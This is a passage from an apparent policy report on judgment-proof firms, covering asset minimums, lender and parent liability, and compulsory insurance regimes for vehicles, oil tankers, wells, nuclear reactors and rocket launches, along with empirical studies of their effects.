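When the victims are well-informed customers, the price already gives even a poor firm a reason to be careful, as in the earlier example. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002) concludes that an asset minimum then does only harm, because such customers buy only when the product is worth its full cost. A minimum would prevent some of those purchases without improving any of them.

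The conclusion holds even if customers can't observe how safe the product is, so long as they know what the firm owns and can infer how careful a firm with those assets will be. Firms will take too little care, but customers will expect this and buy only if the product is still worth having. Shavell also argues that customers need not investigate the firm's finances, because richer firms will publish certified accounts to get a better price. Customers will then suspect that the firms that publish nothing are poorer, so the richest of those will publish too, and so on until almost all have.

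An asset minimum can help if firms have no credible way to disclose their assets. Shavell imagines two careful firms that need a price of at least 15 and two firms with no assets whose product causes expected harm of 50. Two customers value the product at 20 each. The customers can't tell the firms apart, so they expect an average of 25 in uncompensated harm and buy nothing. A minimum that excluded the firms with no assets would let the careful firms sell at a price between 15 and 20. But a government that can check assets well enough to enforce a minimum could publish what it finds instead.

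These assumptions are demanding, since few customers could estimate the chance of a rare accident from a company's balance sheet. The argument is still useful for testing existing laws. Some states impose financial requirements on home builders, whose victims are typically their customers, and Shavell thinks these rules should be cut back. His argument gives no reason to cut back requirements for firms that may injure strangers.

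### Precautions that limit the damage

In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) assume that care makes accidents less harmful rather than less likely, and reach a harsher conclusion about poor firms.

Suppose the earlier measure that halves the harm to $5 billion is a containment system costing $20 million a year. A firm that buys it and can pay for the remaining harm expects to spend $70 million a year, $20 million on the system and $50 million on damages. A firm that doesn't buy it has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything it owns, so its expected loss is below $70 million if it owns less than $7 billion. A firm with $6 billion therefore skips the system, though it could have paid for all of the $5 billion in harm that would remain. In general, a firm will skip proper care if its assets are less than the harm that would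 remain under proper care, plus the cost of care divided by the probability of an accident.

Firms below the threshold take no care at all. In Shavell's model, admitting a firm that is slightly too poor barely reduces social welfare, because the firm is only slightly too careless. In the example here, though, a firm with $6.9 billion is as careless as one with nothing. Kim and Koh show that the best policy may therefore be to exclude every firm below the threshold, and that the asset minimum may have to exceed the harm a careful firm would cause. In the example, the minimum would be $7 billion and the harm $5 billion.

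Whether a full ban is best depends on how much the excluded firms would have gained. A firm with assets just below $7 billion will operate if it gains more than $70 million a year, even though its expected harm is $100 million. Society is better off banning such firms if most of them gain $80 million or $90 million, but better off letting some operate if many gain $150 million.

Kim and Koh also find that letting firms use insurance to meet the requirement never makes society worse off in their model, and that the required total should be at least as high as the best asset minimum. But they assume that the policy pays its full amount in every accident and that the firm keeps whatever it doesn't owe victims. A real liability policy pays only the damages. If a firm with $1 billion in assets and $6 billion of cover had the containment system, its insurer would pay all of the $5 billion in harm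 from an accident, and the firm would keep the roughly $940 million it has left after the premium. The system is therefore worth $9.4 million a year to the firm, less than half its cost, so the firm won't buy it unless the insurer can see the system and reduce the premium for it.

### Other ways to reach the same end

Safety regulation is the obvious alternative where officials know which precautions are worthwhile and can check that firms take them. Shavell leaves it out of the model by assuming that the government cannot observe care, even if insurers can, perhaps because insurers have more expertise. Regulation and insurance can also work together. If officials make our firm buy the $50 million measure, an insurer can charge $40 million without visiting the site, and that premium makes the firm pay for the harm that remains.

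Making a parent company liable works best when the parent is rich and runs the subsidiary closely enough to insist on precautions. A parent with $10 billion would buy the measure to protect itself. The increase in ground pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling suggests that parents respond to this kind of liability. The main difficulty is that companies can rearrange their affairs to avoid it. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that after an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries. Parent liability also doesn't help when a firm has no parent, or when the parent is too poor to pay for the harm.

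Another option is to pay the victims of an insolvent firm before its secured lenders. That might have helped people hit by New York taxis in the 1990s. The right to operate a cab, called a medallion, was worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against it that an injured pedestrian could collect little. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, count tort victims among the creditors who need special protection in bankruptcy. Paying victims before banks would have given the victim in the first section's example all of the company's $10 million instead of $1 million. Changing the order of payment can't help when the firm owns too little, so our firm's victims would still get at most $2 billion.

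Che and Spier warn that paying victims before lenders can also weaken care. In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and earns $200 from the business. Effort worth $18 would reduce the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If the lender comes first, it charges no interest because it can always take the medallion. The owner then has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worth making. If victims come first, the lender demands $333 in repayment to cover its risk. The owner then has only $167 to lose, which is too little to justify the effort. But an owner whose lender always comes first will borrow against the $200 as well and leave nothing for victims. Che and Spier therefore propose that lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a set limit, here $300, and behind them for anything above it.

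Making lenders liable for whatever the firm can't pay goes further. In the taxi example, the lender would demand $389, leaving the owner with only $111 to lose. Such a lender is in effect an insurer, and the extra interest is the premium. If our firm's lender had to pay the $8 billion that the firm could not, it would charge about $80 million a year for the risk. Lender liability is most attractive where banks already inspect their borrowers closely. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried expect lenders who rank behind victims to monitor borrowers too, which would offset the effect of higher interest. In Che and Spier's model, the owner makes less effort because the lender does no such monitoring. The accident in their model is also far more likely than the one in our example, where the risk is 1 per cent and would add much less to the interest on an ordinary loan.

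LoPucki argues that firms could evade new rules on creditor priority, parent companies and lenders much as they evade the present ones. This argument favors requirements that a firm must meet before it starts operating. A firm that has bought a policy can still move its own assets out of reach, but not the insurer's.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Find out who would suffer the harm. If they are customers who can judge the risk, make firms' finances public and require nothing more.
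2. Compare the possible harm with the assets that victims could actually reach. If the assets are sufficient, liability alone may be enough. If the money exists but belongs to a parent or is pledged to a bank, consider parent liability or priority for victims first.
3. List the precautions that matter and ask who can check them. If officials can, order the precautions and require insurance for the harm that remains. If only insurers can (an open question for AI developers), require as much cover as useful firms can afford, since a lower limit also weakens the reward for care.
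4. If nobody can check the precautions, decide which mistake would be worse. Where the main danger is that firms will run activities that aren't worth their risks, require insurance but leave a large first part of every loss with the firm. Where the main danger is carelessness, and most of the firms worth having are rich, an asset minimum is better.
5. If the precautions mainly limit the damage, work out how much a firm must have at stake before it will take them. An asset minimum set just below that amount will admit firms that take no precautions at all.

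## How existing requirements are built

Laws covering motor vehicles, oil tankers, oil and gas wells, nuclear reactors and commercial rocket launches require someone to prove in advance that they could pay for harm. The laws differ in how large a sum they require and in who pays once that sum runs out. Someone injured by a Californian driver may be able to collect only from the driver's small insurance policy, while victims of an American reactor accident can draw on payments from the operators of every large reactor in the country.

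### Motor vehicles

The European Union's Motor Insurance Directive requires each member state to make sure that vehicles based in its territory have liability insurance. A 2021 amendment set the minimum cover for injuries at €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person, and for property damage at €1.3 million per accident. Member states may require more. Each must also have a body that compensates people hurt by uninsured or unidentified drivers.

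California requires far less. Since January 2025 its minimum has been $30,000 for one person's injuries, $60,000 for everyone injured in an accident and $15,000 for property. A vehicle owner can post a bond or deposit cash instead. Insurers report cancelled policies to the state, which suspends the vehicle's registration if the owner does not replace the cover. If a driver with the minimum policy does $500,000 of harm to one person, the victim must try to collect the other $470,000 from the driver or from any underinsured motorist cover the victim has bought.

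### Oil tankers

Victims of an oil spill may struggle to collect from a tanker's owner, because the owner's assets can be thousands of miles away and many shipowners put each ship in a separate company. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a treaty on oil pollution, requires the owner of any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo to hold insurance or another security, such as a bank guarantee. The owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. This liability is capped at an amount that rises with the size of the ship, and the insurance or other security must equal the cap.

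The treaty states its sums in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund values using a basket of currencies. Since November 2003 the cap has been 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. A tanker of 100,000 gross tons therefore needs cover of about 64.5 million SDR. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

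Above the shipowner's cap, an international fund brings the total available to 203 million SDR, and a supplementary fund, which fewer countries have joined, brings it to 750 million. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay for both funds. Each insured ship carries a certificate, and countries in the treaty must stop ships under their own flag from trading without one. They must also ensure that foreign ships using their ports are insured. The United States has not joined this treaty and has its own law on oil spills.

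### Oil and gas wells

Requirements for wells mostly cover the cost of plugging each well and cleaning up around it. Every operator must eventually do this, so the expense is certain, unlike the cost of a rare accident, which an insurer could spread among many firms. The risk is that the operator will have gone out of business by then, so regulators usually require a bond.

Texas requires operators of onshore wells to give the Railroad Commission, the state regulator, a bond, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or cash. The required amount is $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more, or alternatively $2 for each foot of well depth. An operator with 99 wells can therefore post about $505 a well, and one with 1,000 wells only $250, although plugging a well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the operator disappears, a state fund financed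 largely by the industry pays the costs that the security doesn't cover. An operator that lets its security lapse loses its authority to operate.

Federal law requires operators of offshore wells, like those of tankers, to show that they could pay for an oil spill. The amount ranges from $35 million to $150 million, depending on how much oil the worst case would release.

### Nuclear reactors: private insurance first, then every operator

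Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), say it was meant to have money ready for the public after an accident and to bring in private companies that feared enormous claims. At first the government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance. For large reactors, Congress later replaced that promise with payments from the industry. Some writers now want to copy this arrangement for AI developers.

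The first layer is an ordinary liability policy. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) puts the required cover at $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near a plant cannot claim on household insurance. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, so claims from one accident reduce what is left for another.

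For large reactors, *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, requires as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. The required amount therefore depends on what insurers will sell, not on what an accident might cost. Insurance pools had $140 million available in 1979. The requirement was $300 million when GAO wrote *Nuclear Regulation*, and according to the American Nuclear Society it last rose in January 2024, from $450 million to $500 million. The NRC puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. At that rate, a site's premiums would take about 450 years to cover one $500 million loss, even if all the money went to victims.

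The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which every member of an industry must pay after an accident at any one of them. If damage exceeds the first $500 million, all reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts of electricity share the excess equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Each can owe up to about $158 million per accident, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the NRC can add a surcharge of 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor, which raises the total from all sources to about $16.3 billion.

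The table applies these figures to accidents of three sizes.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid by each of the 95 reactors | Left unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $13.7 billion |

Reactor operators pay into the second layer only after an accident. The NRC can collect at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, excluding any surcharge, under *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* in the Code of Federal Regulations. At that rate, all 95 reactors would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full amount would extend into a seventh year. To pay victims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury.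 The operators' later payments repay the advance with interest.

Because operators pay the retrospective premium only after an accident, they must show each year that they could pay it. They can do so with a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities in escrow, or certified accounts showing that enough cash would be available within three months. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on everything the operator owns. It can then suspend the licence of an operator that could repay but does not. A company with 20 reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. The NRC may let such a company pay more slowly, with interest, to avoid undue hardship.

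These retrospective premiums give an operator only a weak reason to make its own plant safer. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, each plant's operator can expect to pay about as much over the years for accidents at other plants as the others pay for accidents at its own, so on average each bears its share of the cost. But if a company with one reactor makes it safer, it keeps only one ninety-fifth of the saving on retrospective premiums, and the other operators get the rest. It has stronger reasons to be careful, above all the risk of losing its plant. The premiums also give operators a reason to care about one another's safety, since each would have to pay for another's mistake.

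The amount of cover in the second layer depends on the number of reactors, and it falls by $158 million for each one that leaves the scheme. An industry of five firms that each promised the same amount would have only $790 million.

For smaller reactors, the required cover varies with the danger. For many of those above 10 megawatts of heat output, the NRC requires $185 per kilowatt, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby and gives more weight to those who live closest. A 50-megawatt reactor needs $9.3 million of cover in an empty district and $18.5 million in a crowded one. The minimum is $4.5 million and the maximum is $74 million. For these reactors, the government still promises up to $500 million more.

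### The cap on nuclear liability

For an accident at a large reactor, the Act also caps the combined liability of the operator and everyone else the scheme protects, including suppliers and contractors, at the total of the two layers and the surcharge. Victims of the $30 billion accident in the table could not sue any of them for the remaining $13.7 billion.

Victims whose claims exceed the cap would have to turn to Congress. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the damage. Congress could vote public money, and the Act expressly leaves it free to tax reactor operators to pay for the relief. But no Congress can bind a later one, so victims could press Congress for money above the cap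 but would have no legal right to it. Once payments exceed 15 per cent of the available funds, the court must also approve a plan for whom to pay first, so that money is left for people who fall ill years later.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the largest American test of this insurance, led to payments far below these limits. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The NRC puts the total for claims and litigation, which ended in 2003, at about $71 million, roughly half of the insurance available at the time.

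Critics call the cap a subsidy. Operators need not pay for, or insure against, damage beyond about $16.3 billion, so nuclear electricity sells for less than its full cost and companies build more reactors than they would if they bore that cost. The cap's value to operators depends on how likely severe accidents are and how much damage they would cause, and nobody knows either well. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage above the cap would be about $840,000 per reactor a year, not far below the premium for the first layer. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would be about $84,000.

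Defenders reply that operators, not taxpayers, finance the cover. Congress supports this in a finding in the U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*, which describes the insurance as funded primarily by retrospective premiums. That is a fair answer for the first $16.3 billion of damage, but it doesn't address damage above that amount.

A better defence of the cap starts from the judgment-proof problem. Without the Act, an operator with $5 billion of assets and a $500 million policy could pay at most $5.5 billion. The cap doesn't reduce what victims could collect from such a company, and with the retrospective premiums they could receive almost $11 billion more. The cap reduces what victims receive only if the operator, its parent or a supplier could pay more than $16.3 billion and would have been liable. The criticism of the cap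 is therefore strongest when it protects large suppliers, and weakest when it protects a company that owns one or two reactors. Congress could have required the premiums without the cap, though operators might then have resisted paying for each other's accidents.

### Rocket launches: calculating a maximum probable loss

Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage it does on the ground in other countries, even if a private company ran the launch. The U.S. Congress created the present launch insurance requirement in 1988 partly because of such treaty duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Congress also wanted to help a young industry, and GAO describes the arrangement as sharing risk between the companies and the government.

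Anyone who wants a licence to launch a rocket or bring one back must show that they could pay the maximum probable loss, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each licence. *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as the largest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch. Under this definition, the chance that losses exceed the figure should be no more than 1 in 10 million for injury and damage to third parties, and no more than 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property.

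The FAA (2021) explains the calculation in a report to Congress. A computer program simulates thousands of ways the rocket could fail at each moment of its flight. Each simulated failure has a probability. The program scatters the debris from each failure over a map of people and buildings, and counts the people it would kill or seriously injure. The FAA then adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

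Suppose the chance of at least 10 casualties is 1 in 2 million, of at least 15 is 1 in 10 million, and of at least 30 is 1 in 200 million. The FAA uses the number of casualties at the 1 in 10 million threshold, which is 15, and counts each at $3 million, giving $45 million for deaths and injuries. It calculates damage to buildings the same way, using a second probability curve.

American companies made 154 commercial launches in 2024. At that pace, if every operator insured exactly up to the threshold and the simulations were right, claims would exceed the insurance about once in 65,000 years. The accuracy of the simulations is the more important assumption. When the FAA wrote its report, no launch or reentry it had licensed had killed or seriously injured a member of the public, so it had no such claims to check its estimates against. It could still calculate a sum because engineers know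 a good deal about how rockets break up and where the pieces fall.

The dollar value assigned to each casualty is also open to question. The FAA had used $3 million since the first licence in 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A study it commissioned in 2015 suggested roughly doubling the FAA's figure. That would roughly double the part of the required sum that covers deaths and injuries, even if the danger stayed the same.

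Before 2015 the FAA used a cruder method. It estimated the area that falling debris would cover, multiplied that by population density, allowed for fires and collapsed buildings, and added 50% for property damage. The method was simple and tended to produce high figures, but it worked poorly for small rockets in remote places.

The FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) gives some required sums from November 2016. A Falcon 9 taking supplies from Cape Canaveral to the space station needed $45 million of third-party cover during flight, and two versions of the Atlas V rocket needed $261 million. A Zenit rocket launched from a platform in the Pacific needed only $10 million. Some of these figures come from the older method, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest how much a company can save by flying over empty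 water.

The law caps required coverage at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or at the most that insurers worldwide will sell at reasonable cost, if that is less. No third-party requirement on the 2016 list came near $500 million, but several launches had to carry the full $100 million for government property.

The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss. If Congress approves the money, the government pays successful claims above the required sum, up to a limit of $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion by 2016. It does not cover anyone for their own wilful misconduct. Above that limit, the company or whoever else is liable must pay. The government makes no such commitment to companies flying reusable suborbital rockets under permits rather than licences. The government's commitment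 was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that a defence bill extended it to September 2028.

### Getting the insurer's money to the victim

An ordinary liability policy is a contract between the insurer and the insured, so a victim usually has to win a judgment against the insured before claiming from the insurer. That can take years, as it did for the Maldonado-Andino family, and is harder if the defendant is bankrupt or dissolved. Many compulsory insurance laws therefore let victims claim directly from the insurer, which lawyers call direct action.

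Victims of tanker spills can sue the insurer directly under the 1992 treaty, as can victims of road accidents throughout the European Union. In California, motor policies must let a victim sue the insurer, but only after the victim wins a judgment against the driver. The policies must also provide that the driver's bankruptcy does not release the insurer.

The tanker treaty does not let an insurer refuse to pay victims because the shipowner hid a defect when it bought the policy, reported the spill late or stopped paying premiums, though these could be good reasons not to pay the owner. Direct action would be of little use without this rule. The insurer can refuse if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. Otherwise it can use only the defences the owner would have had, such as that an act of war caused the spill, and it cannot plead the owner's bankruptcy.

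The launch rules address the same problem by requiring certain terms in the policy. The insurer remains bound if the insured becomes insolvent, and unpaid premiums do not invalidate the policy. If one insured party breaks the policy's terms, the insurer can refuse cover only to that party and must keep covering the others, including the government, the customer and the contractors. This protects victims less completely than the tanker treaty does, because the party that broke the terms may be the one that owes the damages.

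Launch policies must also pay from the first dollar, unless the company has put the deductible in escrow or shown that it holds the money free of other claims. The deductible therefore cannot delay payment if the company becomes insolvent. The policy must list every exclusion. If insurers do not cover a risk at reasonable rates, the government's promise to pay applies to it from the first dollar, subject to the same approval by Congress.

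The nuclear law removes some of the operator's defences as well as the insurer's. If the NRC declares an accident extraordinary, the operator can no longer argue that it was not at fault, so victims need to prove only that the accident harmed them.

Finally, the authorities must find out before cover ends. A tanker's insurance cannot normally end until three months after the authorities receive notice, which gives them time to withdraw the ship's certificate. A launch company must give the FAA 30 days' notice and get its approval before reducing or cancelling cover. A reactor operator must show the NRC, at least 30 days before a policy ends, that it has renewed the policy or found a substitute. Both the NRC and the FAA can suspend or revoke a licence if cover falls below the required level.

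### The five regimes compared

The table uses the European rules for vehicles, the 1992 treaty for tankers and the Texas rules for onshore wells. The last two columns describe large American reactors and licensed American launches.

| | Vehicles | Tankers | Wells | Reactors | Launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who proves means | Vehicle owner | Shipowner | Operator | Licence holder | Licence holder |
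| For what harm | Injury and property damage | Oil pollution | Plugging and clean-up | Injury, property damage and evacuation costs | Injury and property damage, including to government property |
| How much | At least €6.45 million for injuries and €1.3 million for property | Rises with ship size, to 89.77 million SDR | $25,000 to $250,000, or $2 a foot | $500 million a site, then up to $158 million a reactor after an accident | Maximum probable loss, to $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property |
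| In what form | Insurance | Insurance or other security | Bond, letter of credit or cash | Insurance, own resources or another approved form, plus a guarantee of later premiums | Insurance, escrow or reserved funds |
| Who pays above the limit | The driver | Funds paid for by oil receivers, to 750 million SDR where both apply | The operator, then a state fund | Congress, if it chooses | The government within a limit, then whoever is liable |
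| If cover lapses | National penalties; a compensation body pays victims | The ship may not trade | The operator may not operate | The NRC may suspend or revoke the licence | No launch; the FAA may suspend or revoke the licence or impose a fine |

Legislators have set the amount in four ways. A flat sum, as for vehicles, is the easiest to administer, but it suits only activities whose accidents are broadly similar in size. A formula based on a ship's tonnage or a small reactor's output roughly tracks the danger and leaves little room for dispute. Formulas can go wrong, though, as in the Texas scale for wells, where the security per well falls as an operator adds wells within a band. Requiring as much cover as the market will sell, as the nuclear law does, ensures that operators can buy it, but it may not be enough. Only the launch rules start from an estimate of the harm. This gives companies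 a reason to choose a safer flight path, but it requires a regulator that can simulate the accident.

Who pays for losses above the limit affects incentives as well as victims. Oil receivers and reactor operators pay for accidents in their own industries, so the price of oil or electricity reflects at least some of the risk. Taxpayers are not paid for covering losses from a launch, so the government's promise to rocket companies looks more like a subsidy than the nuclear retrospective premiums do. Unlike the nuclear law, however, the launch law leaves companies liable for the very largest losses.

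Taking away a licence protects the public only if the danger ends when the activity does. Grounding a rocket removes the launch danger, but an abandoned well can keep leaking and a closed reactor site may still hold used fuel. San Onofre Unit 1 in California no longer generates electricity, but the NRC still counts it among the 95 reactors whose licensees would have to pay after an accident.

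## Whether such requirements have reduced harm

A financial responsibility requirement may push weak firms out of the industry, lead the remaining firms to take more care, and get victims paid. Any of these can happen without the others. Accidents fall when the most careless firms leave, even if the rest take no more care, and a generous insurance policy can pay every victim in full while making the insured more careless. The most useful studies cover oil and gas wells in Texas, fuel tanks in Michigan and cars across the United States. The requirements for wells and tanks seem to have reduced harm, but compulsory car insurance may have increased it.

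### Weak firms leave

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the effects of a Texas law, passed in June 2001, that required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or other security. An earlier rule, from 1991, had covered only some operators. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month that the state regulator had assigned and the operator could not change. For a year, therefore, some operators had to comply while similar ones did not yet, and the paper used this difference in timing to measure what the requirement did.

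The share of operators leaving the industry each year rose from about 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* breaks the exits down by operator size. The table shows the percentage of operators in each group that left, in years running from March to February.

| Operators by output | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
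| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

A fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. Texas now lets an operator with ten wells post $25,000, nearly a year's revenue for a firm near the top of the smallest fifth. An operator that did not want to tie up its own cash had to persuade a surety to back it. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the surety's price depended on the driller's safety record and ability to pay environmental costs, and the drillers with the worst records left the market.

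The number of firms leaving fell below its earlier level in 2003 and stayed low for years. Some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have gone soon anyway, so the jump that year may exaggerate the lasting effect. Not every exit was a gain, since the cost of arranging a bond might have led a small operator that did little harm to close.

Other operators took over many of the wells. In the year the requirement took effect, 15.6 per cent of the leases held by the smallest 60 per cent of operators passed to an unrelated company, compared with 9.0 per cent in the years just before and after. For their best leases, the figures were 12.8 and 3.9 per cent. Small operators transferred leases mostly in the month of their licence renewal and the two months before it, so it is hard to attribute the transfers to a general change in the industry. The largest fifth of operators transferred no more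 leases than usual.

Output at the smallest 80 per cent of operators fell by about 5 per cent when they became subject to the requirement. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and its cost to society may have exceeded its value. This fits Shavell's prediction that such a requirement would stop some activities that aren't worth their risks.

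### More care, or fewer careless firms?

Texas had fewer new orphan wells, which are wells that operators abandon without plugging, after the law. Operators leaving the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about 3 afterwards, according to Boomhower. Measured per lease, orphaning fell by about two-thirds among the smallest 80 per cent of operators and did not clearly change among the rest. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 22 to 24 per cent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of drilling rigs at work.

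A national change in the oil business might have caused these results, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had not changed its rules. In this comparison, the increase in exits was slightly larger, at 7.5 percentage points, and the fall in the share of departing firms that left orphan wells was almost the same. The estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 per cent.

The blowout figure is the least reliable. Half of the state's records lacked the permit number needed to link a blowout to a company, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals and could not show that small drillers were responsible for the improvement. Boomhower also dates the change in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before any operator needed a bond under the new law. Drillers had a reason to improve early, since a surety would look at their record, but the earlier date makes other causes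 harder to rule out. The fall in violations is barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

The evidence on orphan wells is stronger, though Boomhower counted them from a 2014 list that omits wells the state had already plugged. If the state plugged the oldest wells first, the list omits more wells from before the law than from after it, and the true improvement was larger.

The share of the improvement that came from extra care is harder to determine. Boomhower counted orphan wells only among firms that were leaving, so the fall can't simply reflect fewer firms. Firms that left after the phase-in must have plugged or sold wells that earlier leavers would have abandoned. But they had all met the requirement at least once, and many of the worst firms had already gone. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better behavior from that of a better set of firms.

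Fuel tanks provide clearer evidence about how insurance affects care. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground tanks, most of them at gas stations, to show that they can pay up to $1 million for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that insured owners at a price that did not depend on how likely their tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own. Tank owners in Michigan then had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks.

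In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed individual sites over 14 years and compared Michigan with neighboring states that had kept their funds. After the change, the fraction of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to its neighbors. They estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and, at an average of $125,000 a leak, saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

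Studies of insurance often can't tell whether cover makes people careless or careless people buy more cover. That was less of a problem here because, where a subsidized fund existed, it was the cheapest choice for safe and risky owners alike, so the two groups did not split between the fund and private insurance. Michigan also does not seem to have closed its fund because its tanks were getting safer. According to a report at the time, the state was expected to have a larger clean-up problem than others.

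Most leaks came from bare steel tanks and pipes that rusted. Owners could replace them with fibreglass ones, add a second wall or install equipment that slowed the rust, and an insurer can easily check for any of these. Yin and his co-authors attribute the improvement to owners closing or replacing leak-prone tanks because their insurer gave them a financial reason to. Replacing a tank is a way of taking more care, while closing one is closer to a weak firm leaving the industry.

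Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since reporting one could raise their premium. The study relies on reported leaks, so hidden ones would make the improvement look larger than it was. The penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, which must have discouraged hiding leaks but may not have stopped it entirely. Federal deadlines for better tanks fell in the same period, but they applied in every state. The comparison still depends on one state's change of policy, so anything else that happened only in Michigan could have affected the result.

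Owners in all these states had to have cover, so the study compares two ways of meeting a requirement and can't show what would have happened without one. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue for the requirement itself. They reason that small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy, that regulators don't have the staff to inspect every tank, and that checking whether an owner has a policy takes much less work than checking how the owner maintains the tanks. They also conclude that insurance reduced leaks, but that effect depends on insurers checking the maintenance that regulators no longer check.

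### Insured drivers may be less careful

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. During that time, many states made car insurance compulsory. Many also adopted no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and are less able to sue the other driver.

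States with more insured drivers may differ from others in wealth, roads or traffic, so comparing their death rates directly would be misleading. Cohen and Dehejia instead used instrumental variables, a statistical technique that relies on something that changes how many people are insured and affects road deaths only through that change. They found that more insurance led to more deaths, and estimated separately that the cut in liability under no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 per cent. NBER's summary of their work, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10 per cent, so the size of the no-fault effect is uncertain.

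The summary lists several possible reasons. Insured drivers may go faster, drink before driving, or drive more. Some may also buy older cars without airbags or stop wearing seat belts, which mainly endangers themselves and their passengers. A count of deaths can't separate these reasons. The distinction matters for policy because a premium based on mileage would discourage extra driving but not drunk driving.

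The main reason to doubt the result is that a state may change its insurance law at the same time as its traffic enforcement, or because its roads are becoming more dangerous. In either case the technique would wrongly attribute deaths with another cause to insurance. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, has a similar result to Cohen and Dehejia's, linking increases in the minimum amount of cover to higher death rates. But this association is weaker evidence of cause, because a state with a growing number of serious crashes has an obvious reason to raise its minimum.

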